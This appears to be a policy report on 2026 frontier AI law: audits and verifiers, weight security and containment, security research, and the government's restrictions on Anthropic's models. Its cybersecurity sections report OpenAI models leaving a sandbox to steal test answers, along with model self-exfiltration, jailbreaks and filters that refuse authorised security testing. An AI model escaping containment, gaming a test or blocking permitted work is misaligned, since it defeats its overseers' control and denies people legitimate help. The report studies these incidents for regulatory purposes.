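Under both texts the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer has to hire an auditor every year, but neither text sets a date for finishing the audit, so a slow auditor could delay the publication of bad findings for a long time.

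An audit like this should catch a developer that doesn't follow its own written policy, as the Midas Project alleges of OpenAI and its risk tiers, but it doesn't strengthen a weak policy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose framework is cursory and general. An auditor could truthfully certify that xAI follows it.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, also doubts that the Illinois audit will stay rigorous. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but mostly not for AI safety, and it doesn't explicitly empower any state agency to write them. The federal bill would instead have auditors follow generally accepted "approaches", an even vaguer term.

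### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

Section 5 of the bill sets out the system for very large frontier developers. Their verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), need a licence from the Commerce Department.

An applicant for a licence submits a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. A verifier loses its licence if it departs seriously from the plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough. In the last case, the verifier has a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

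The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. The licensing rules may first take 180 days, so the duty would probably begin at least 18 months after enactment.

Once hired, the verifier can see unredacted records and has access to staff and systems. It also covers the developer's internal use of its models. The developer may impose security rules on the verifier only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier must disclose any material limit on its work. The verifier then reports at least every six months, and each report starts a fixed exchange:

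| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes |
| 21 | The verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report |

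If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to answer, and the regulator receives the answer and the verifier's opinion within 21 days of the supplementary report.

This is a good procedure for producing a record. The regulator gets the report on the same day as the developer, so the developer cannot negotiate the findings away. The written response also commits the developer to specific actions that can be checked in the next report.

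However, section 5 does not require the developer to make the fixes. If the verifier says that the filter must block 99% of dangerous requests, the developer can reply that it disagrees and will change nothing. The verifier calls this inadequate on day 21, the Under Secretary has the opinion by day 30, and the developer keeps selling the model. The bill's fines apply to a developer that hires no verifier, withholds access, misses a deadline or misrepresents something in its report to the regulator. Bullock found much the same weakness in the June draft.

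The July text lets the Commerce Department write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase is in a list of rules for licensing verifiers, so a court might decide that it gives the department no power over developers.

The bill provides a stronger remedy only if the danger is imminent. In that case, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Letting the Under Secretary order the recommended fixes after an unfavourable opinion would close the gap for models that have inadequate safeguards but pose no imminent danger.

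The penalties also appear to contain a drafting error. The U.S. House of Representatives' text fines developers for violating subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports. The penalties omit subsection (l), which requires developers to keep the assessment reports and supporting materials for five years.

### Can anyone measure the standard?

The verifier has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The natural reading is a comparison of expected values. A model passes if

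B > p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + …

where B is the expected yearly benefit, each H is the cost of one kind of catastrophe and each p is its yearly probability. Take an invented model worth $20 billion a year to society, and value a life at $10 million, which is roughly what US agencies use. For a single kind of catastrophe, the break-even probability is B/H:

| Catastrophe | Cost | The model passes if the yearly probability is below |
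|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack at the bill's property threshold | $1 billion | No limit; it would pass even with 19 such attacks a year |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 20% |
| 10 million deaths | $100 trillion | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |

The first two results are far too lenient. Few people would accept a model with a 15% chance each year of killing 10,000 people, however useful it was.

The probability in the last row is hard to estimate because no AI model has caused a catastrophe of that size. One competent verifier might put it at 1 in 1,000 and fail the model, while another might put it at 1 in 100,000 and pass it. The benefit is uncertain too, and the bill has no rule for counting it. If the developer's previous model already provides $18 billion of the $20 billion, the new one adds only $2 billion, and the limit for the worst case falls to 1 in 50,000. For a model that the developer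 uses only in-house, the main benefit may be better models later, which is even harder to value.

The standard also doesn't require cheap improvements. Suppose the risk of the worst catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, for an expected annual loss of $10 billion, and a filter costing $50 million a year would halve that risk. The filter would prevent $5 billion of expected loss a year, a hundred times its cost. The model still passes without the filter, because $20 billion already exceeds $10 billion.

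A better rule would require every safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The verifier would still need to estimate the risk, but not the model's total benefit, and even a large error in the estimate would often not change the answer. This filter, for example, would be worth buying even if the true risk were a tenth of the estimate. In practice, verifiers will probably use capability thresholds and tests of safeguards instead. The Under Secretary would then set much of the real standard by approving each verifier's plan and writing minimum requirements for assessments.

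### Choosing, paying and suing the verifier

The developer chooses and pays the verifier. Bullock argues that auditors in this position compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and expects the same in Illinois. King thinks competition will reward quality, since no developer wants a verifier that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. But a verifier can be quick, competent and cheap and still be lenient. The pressure to be lenient would be worse than in ordinary auditing because there are so few very large frontier developers. A verifier with two clients loses half its business if one leaves, and section 5 does not stop a developer from changing verifiers after a bad report.

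The federal bill has some protections that Illinois lacks. The Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke licences. The defence against losing a licence also rewards verifiers for reporting problems, so nervous verifiers might report too many. The Under Secretary may require an extra assessment, apparently from a different verifier, to reproduce earlier findings. Using that power regularly, on randomly chosen cases, would make leniency riskier. Better still, the regulator could assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. Bullock preferred the June draft's auditing rules to those of Illinois, and King quotes him calling the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

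There may also not be enough qualified verifiers. Groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular already test frontier models, but a verifier must also judge governance and monitoring. King expects former engineers from the AI companies and staff of government safety institutes to set up new firms. The engineers have the skills but may hold shares in the companies they would assess, which could conflict with the licence's requirement of independence from the industry. The bill helps by letting a verifier subcontract specialised work, such as a biology assessment, while remaining responsible for it. Congress's Government Accountability Office would also report every year on the market's capacity and independence. Still, if only one firm were licensed at first, its licence would start the bill's time limit for every very large developer, and it could have them all as clients.

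Under the bill, people could sue a verifier after a catastrophe only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its legal obligations cannot have committed wilful misconduct. If a careless verifier approves a model that then causes $5 billion of damage to a power grid without hurting anyone, the grid's owners have no claim against the verifier.

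The case for immunity is that a small firm could not insure itself against a catastrophe, so nobody competent would enter the market without protection. That argument supports a limit on damages better than it supports near-total immunity. Bullock thinks only the uncertain prospect of lawsuits will discourage rubber-stamp audits in Illinois, and the bill removes most of that prospect for federal verifiers. It also does not fine them for false reports. The main sanction is loss of the licence, so deterrence depends heavily on the regulator's willingness to revoke it.

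### Private regulators or government testers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary system of private regulators. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards, and a developer could join one or none. Each body would audit its members once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable for its own operations, including the escape of a model from its test environment.

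Ball wants to avoid a system in which juries without expertise write the first safety standards case by case. He also argues that liability for misuse has no natural limit when the product is general intelligence, and that competing private bodies could find better ways to supervise it than a single agency could.

Ball's remedy for lenient regulators is stronger than anything in the FRONTIER Act. If a private body loses its licence, all its members lose their legal protection, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a lax regulator that its less careful competitors are joining. Under the federal bill, the clients of a disgraced verifier only have to find another one. Ball calls his sanction a blunt instrument. If one private regulator certified most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose nearly the whole industry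 to lawsuits at once.

Because the design is voluntary, developers that expect to fail can also stay out, though they would still face ordinary lawsuits. The protection also covers some of the worst harms, such as a terrorist's use of a model. Ball suggests limits, such as full protection only below $500 million in property damage. That would be sensible, since harms at the $1 billion threshold that US statutes use for a catastrophe would then not get full protection.

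The SAFE AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach by putting government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators do not depend on the companies for business, and working on site every day lets them see in-house models long before release. They may also have access to classified information, for instance about nuclear weapons, that a private firm could not use. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* says AI companies have an economic incentive to exaggerate what their models can do, so the government needs to be able to check. Bullock adds that serious intervention may become necessary within a few years, that only the federal government could carry it out, and that it cannot build the expertise in months.

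Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can do this work well, since its Zero Energy test is among the most demanding. But evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may adopt its views, and some will hope for a job there. An administration could also use their findings against a company it dislikes, particularly if the same department can block the model. Private verifiers give some protection against this misuse, because the government would have to dispute a signed outside opinion.

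A statute can combine the two approaches, and probably should. Government testers are best placed to measure dangerous capabilities and repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests, while verifiers can do the slower work of examining governance and internal controls. The US government currently tests only what companies choose to submit. The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

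### The White House Accord's auditors

Six companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors without a statute requiring them to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

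The Accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

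These commitments are voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company that hires an auditor by 31 December meets the deadline even if it never receives a report. The published list also does not specify what the auditor must examine, how independent it must be or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so at first an auditor may have little to audit against except any safety framework the company already has.

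## The duty of cybersecurity

A developer's filter, even one a verifier has approved, protects nobody once a thief has copied the weights and runs the model without it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, explains that thieves would want the weights because training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and engineering. Someone who has the weights can skip all that and needs only the model's design and enough chips to run it. RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked and could not be recovered.

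A cybersecurity duty may also need to cover containment, which keeps a model out of other people's computers. Most frontier AI texts deal mainly with weight security, which protects a model from theft. Weight security would not have prevented the break-ins at Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 and Hugging Face in July, because the OpenAI models that carried them out had not been stolen.

### What the texts protect

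CSIS compared nine frameworks and found security measures in all except a proposal by Anthropic, an omission it thought surprising. Anthropic's newer proposal (2026) would treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, whereas California requires that someone be hurt.

The table compares the wording of Article 55 with that of the Code's safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), *California SB 53* (2025) and the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act.

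| Text | What the developer must do | What the duty protects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| EU Code | Set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it defends against, and meet it | The model, against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft |
| SB 53 | Describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", and follow them | Unreleased weights, against modification or transfer "by internal or external parties" |
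| FRONTIER Act | Describe its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights", and follow it | Nonpublic weights, against unauthorised modification or transfer |

California's word "unreleased" is ambiguous for a model that customers can use online but cannot download, because the company has released the model but not its weights. The federal word "nonpublic" removes this ambiguity. The Code avoids the problem by keeping its security duties in force until the public can download the weights or the developer has securely deleted them.

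The federal drafters also left out California's phrase about internal or external parties. This removes the only express mention of insiders in the American wording, but it may make the duty easier to apply when a model copies its own weights to another computer, because the federal text covers any unauthorised transfer, whoever or whatever makes it. In California, a developer could argue that the duty doesn't cover such a transfer because a model is not a "party".

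The Code is much more detailed than the other three. Signatories must keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, run background checks on staff who could access them, and have people attack the defences to find gaps. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code also includes sandboxing models as a containment measure, but its stated purpose is to reduce the risk of "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the developer's systems.

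### RAND's five security levels

Whether security is "adequate" depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, has become the usual way to describe this. It identifies 38 ways to steal model weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added measure | Independent layers of defence |
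|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login | – |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
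| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 |

SL4's hardware limit on how fast data can leave works because model weights are large. Suppose they take up 2 terabytes. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, and the security team has time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, and some thought they would severely hamper legitimate work.

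The experts agreed on the lower levels but not on SL4 and SL5. Some believed that SL3 measures were enough against anyone, others that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

A nonprofit task force now wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force consulted security staff from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft would disconnect development from outside networks and put the weights in even more isolated enclaves. Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one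 model across distant data centres. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

It is hard to know how secure developers are today. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, gives an outsider's estimate that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3, which would leave their weights exposed to a determined government. Anthropic's policies usefully describe the attackers it means to stop, but they don't show that it can stop them. An earlier version covered corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. A forum post that quotes it, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that the corporate spies would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The third version also requires protection against insiders, according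 to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to SL4, but this recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that level.

### Three events of 2026

In October the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no model weights, source code or conversations, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026).

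The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different failure, which Anthropic had already dealt with in April. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, with no filter blocking biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights.

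The third event is the July escape, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The table assumes that each text covered the models and was in force and enforceable at the time.

| Event | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Anthropic's business systems | Possibly a breach, if weak network protection put the model at risk | No breach | No breach |
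| Contractors' use of an API key | Arguably a breach, because the Code covers unauthorised access | No breach | No breach |
| OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face | Probably no breach of the security duty; possibly of the duty to reduce systemic risk | A breach only if OpenAI broke its own framework | The same; the escape would probably be reportable |

Unless the developer had promised wider protection in its framework, neither American text would cover the first two events, because nobody altered or transferred any weights. A developer that broke such a promise could breach either text.

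That result is too lenient. Internal messages can contain research methods that would help a competitor train a better model, and in 2023 a hacker reportedly took information about OpenAI's technology from its messaging system. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that this knowledge is harder to isolate than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. RAND proposes five separate security levels for it. Ordinary data-protection law should govern the salary records in Anthropic's systems, but a frontier AI statute should cover research secrets that could help someone build a dangerous model.

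The contractors' case shows a simpler gap in the American wording, which doesn't cover unauthorised use of an unfiltered model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't need the weights if they can use the model without its filters. Adding "or use" after "transfer" would cover this use.

### Writing a containment duty

The Hugging Face case fits the European security duty poorly. OpenAI had a sandbox, and its models left the sandbox to steal test answers, apparently not to copy themselves. Article 55's general duty to reduce systemic risk fits better, because the Code counts loss of control as such a risk. But the Commission would have to show OpenAI had left that risk unacceptably high, which is harder than showing it had skipped a required precaution.

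A statute could list the precautions directly, and those OpenAI took are a reasonable starting point. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that for Astra and its other cyber models, the company introduced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of weights, and broader monitoring.

Isolation would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent needed the internet for its research. Such an agent needs limits on what it may do online, such as a rule that it can read public pages but not try to get past a login or access restriction. The developer also has to enforce those limits from outside the model and watch for attempts to break them.

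The duty to contain a model should begin before the model reaches the developer's highest danger rating. OpenAI's highest rating is "Critical", which applies if, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model at that level, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. A containment duty that began at "Critical" would therefore have missed the models that escaped in July. It would be safer to require containment whenever a developer tests a frontier model's hacking ability or runs it as an agent without the usual safeguards.

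Securing a model's weights against theft partly overlaps with containing the model itself. An isolated network hinders both thieves and a model trying to escape, but background checks on staff don't help contain a model. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider and expect many defences against foreign governments to work against it too. However, their first draft has no measures specific to misaligned models.

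### Three ways to write the duty

Americans for Responsible Innovation favours a general duty of reasonable security because it gives the public recourse against a company that fails to protect it. It cited the pre-signing version of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The duty can adapt as attacks change, but a court may judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do. If the whole industry is at SL3, a company at SL3 looks reasonable even though a foreign government could steal from it. Article 55's standard of "adequate" security is slightly better because it invites comparison with the danger instead of with other companies. The Code makes this explicit by requiring enough security to keep the risks from theft acceptable.

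A statute could require developers to meet **a named security level or standard**. Developers would know in advance what to build, and auditors could check it. But RAND warns that its levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They could also become outdated. Now that an AI model can break into a hardened but undefended test network for $168, criminals may soon manage attacks that RAND's experts expected only from states. A statute could avoid some of these problems by naming the types of attackers that a developer must withstand and letting a regulator update the required measures.

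SB 53 relies on disclosure alone, and so does the FRONTIER Act unless its regulations add more. Those regulations would have to address weight security, so the disclosure requirement could become a security standard. Disclosure alone works worse for security than for most other subjects, because developers have a good reason to keep the details secret. Both texts allow redactions to protect cybersecurity. But a developer reveals little by naming the attackers it defends against, so a statute could require developers to publish this information and show the detailed measures only to the regulator.

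| Method | Open-weight models | Insiders | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable security | Protection makes sense only until publication | Covered if a careful company would guard against them | The duty can take account of their means |
| Named level | The statute must say when protection ends | Covered from SL3 upwards | The same level costs them proportionally more |
| Disclosure, as in the American texts | The duty ends when the weights become public | SB 53 mentions them; the FRONTIER Act doesn't | No duty below the "large" thresholds |

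Guarding the developer's copy of a model is pointless once anyone can download the weights. The decision whether to publish them is therefore more important, and a statute should require the developer to assess the risk of publishing first. Otherwise, the developer could end its security duty by publishing the weights.

The Code goes further and exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. This makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief could download the better model, but not for containment, because a weaker model can still break into other people's computers. Yet the exemption covers the Code's whole security commitment, including the sandboxes. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other is better at everything else.

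Small developers need different treatment under the two duties. Full SL4 protection could ruin a small company, and a regulator might reasonably set a lower level if its model is less dangerous. But a thief wants the model regardless of the company's revenue. The American texts would impose no security duty on a lab with no revenue, even if its model were far above the compute threshold. Basic containment costs less than defending against a foreign government, so every frontier developer should have to provide it.

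### Authorised security research

Security professionals break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They increasingly use AI agents, which may work for hours without supervision. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both list a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen, but neither defines "cyberattack". An authorised test run by an AI agent could therefore look like the cyberattacks that developers must prevent.

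*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 post on the disclose.io blog, explains how this could affect researchers. No ordinary test will kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and none of the laws makes researchers liable. But a developer has to plan for cyberattacks in its framework, and its filters often can't distinguish a tester from a criminal, so the safest course for the company is to refuse both. The post presents the laws' effect on filters as an inference, since developers refused such requests before the laws existed. As an example of the harm, it cites Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, in which commercial models' safeguards blocked the first attempts to analyse the attack and staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers.

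The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has a better definition of a cyberattack, one that requires access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". This excludes tests done with the owner's permission. The definition is in a whistleblower protection section that has been in force since October, so it mainly affects what employees can report. Other legislatures could still copy it into their definitions of catastrophic risk.

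Drafters should not copy all of Connecticut's wording, which also requires the intruder to impair the integrity or availability of data or a system. A model that secretly copied every record in a hospital would do neither, although the Act covers theft separately. In the Cathedral case, Anthropic says that Cathedral broke the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, while Cathedral says that it followed research standards. That dispute might not matter under Connecticut's wording, because reading salary records does not impair the data or the system. Adding "confidentiality" to "integrity or availability" would make authorisation the deciding question, as it should be.

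Authorisation matters even more when a definition is broader. Michigan's pending HB 4668 covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which includes attacks that a human directs. The FRONTIER Act similarly covers help with a "cyber weapon", another term it doesn't define. Testers often write software that exploits a flaw to prove it is real, so the exemption should apply to that term too.

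A definition does not oblige developers to help researchers. The disclose.io post therefore proposes a clause stating that the law does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user may test. A company's lawyers could cite this clause when an auditor asks why it allows such requests. The clause would not help a model verify that a system's owner has given permission, and a criminal can lie about having it. Developers can check users' identities and contracts, but that favours people at established institutions over independent researchers. A statute could let developers ask for proof while requiring those that restrict hacking help to publish how independent researchers can qualify for it.

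## Reasons, notice and hearing in US law, and two restrictions imposed in 2026

Even if a developer tests and secures its model, officials may decide that the model is too dangerous to leave in use. The US government had no frontier AI statute when it restricted Anthropic's models twice in 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls, and the Pentagon used two laws meant to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Both times, Anthropic objected that it had not received the government's evidence or a fair chance to answer it.

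A reasons-giving requirement obliges an authority to state the facts and grounds for its decision. Notice means informing the affected party of the action, normally beforehand. A hearing is that party's chance to respond, often only in writing.

### What stated reasons do

In March 2026 the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could switch off its model during a military operation, and it dropped the claim within a month. If an official has to explain in writing how a developer would do this, someone has to find out, and may discover that the developer can't.

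Reasons also let the developer correct a mistake or repair a fault. A developer that knows which request got past its filter can train the filter to block that request, but if it knows only that its model endangers national security, it has to guess what to fix.

Finally, reasons give a court something to review. Judges are badly placed to decide whether a model is dangerous, but they can decide whether the evidence supports an official's stated reasons. Writing them down also makes it harder for the government to change its justification later.

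### The rules in US law

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how most federal agencies act. Three of its provisions matter most here:

- Section 555(e) requires an agency that denies a written application to give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds, unless the denial explains itself or confirms an earlier one.
- Section 558(c) requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts, and a chance to comply, before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency can skip this if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it.
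- Section 706(2)(A) tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful.

Section 558(c) protects only licences, and no US law requires a licence to release a model in the United States. The section would matter if Congress required government approval before release.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order by the grounds the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend it later with a better argument. But the agency can reconsider the case and reach the same result for new reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission did this after *Chenery* and won in 1947.

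*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) set the usual test for whether an agency's reasons are adequate. Transport officials had scrapped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary, partly because the officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency fails the test if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

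The Fifth Amendment also sets a minimum that Congress can't remove by exempting an agency from the APA. The government may not take liberty or property without due process of law, and this protects companies too. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far extra procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much that procedure would burden the government.

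The government normally has to give notice before it acts, but it can act immediately in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down a mine if it put the public in imminent danger. It did so because the law gave inspectors fairly specific criteria and gave mine owners a prompt review afterwards. The Interior Department had five days to answer a request for temporary relief.

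The duty also applies in national security cases. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind-farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. In 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them, after a review by CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that due process entitled the company to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence.

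### The export-control letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

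Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

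Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

News reports differ on whether the letter gave a reason. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The reports can both be right because the letter stated a legal ground but not the facts behind it. The export regulations allow such a letter if there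 is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Lutnick invoked that risk but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Those facts emerged later, in conflicting versions. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

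Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test.

If Lutnick had set out the facts, people would have had less room to dispute what the jailbreak could do, whether rival models could do it too, and when the government first asked for a repair. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on 14 June. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked many of the same questions in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked what criteria the department would use to lift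 the restriction. Jay Obernolte, one of the four, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary in charge of export controls, publicly defended the decision in July. He told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing body. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials could have explained in written reasons how they reconciled that view with an order to cut off the model.

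### The easing and the withdrawal

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. More than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Mythos again, but the restrictions on Fable stayed. Lutnick wrote in his second letter that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time.

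He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and computing power for research.

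So the company did get a kind of hearing, but only after the shutdown. Its staff met officials almost daily, reviewed the Amazon report and fixed the flaw within 18 days. This happened in private, so other developers could not learn from it what kind of jailbreak would lead to an order against them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce and notes that the possibility of another shutdown could complicate the company's plans to sell shares.

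### What the export-control exemption removes

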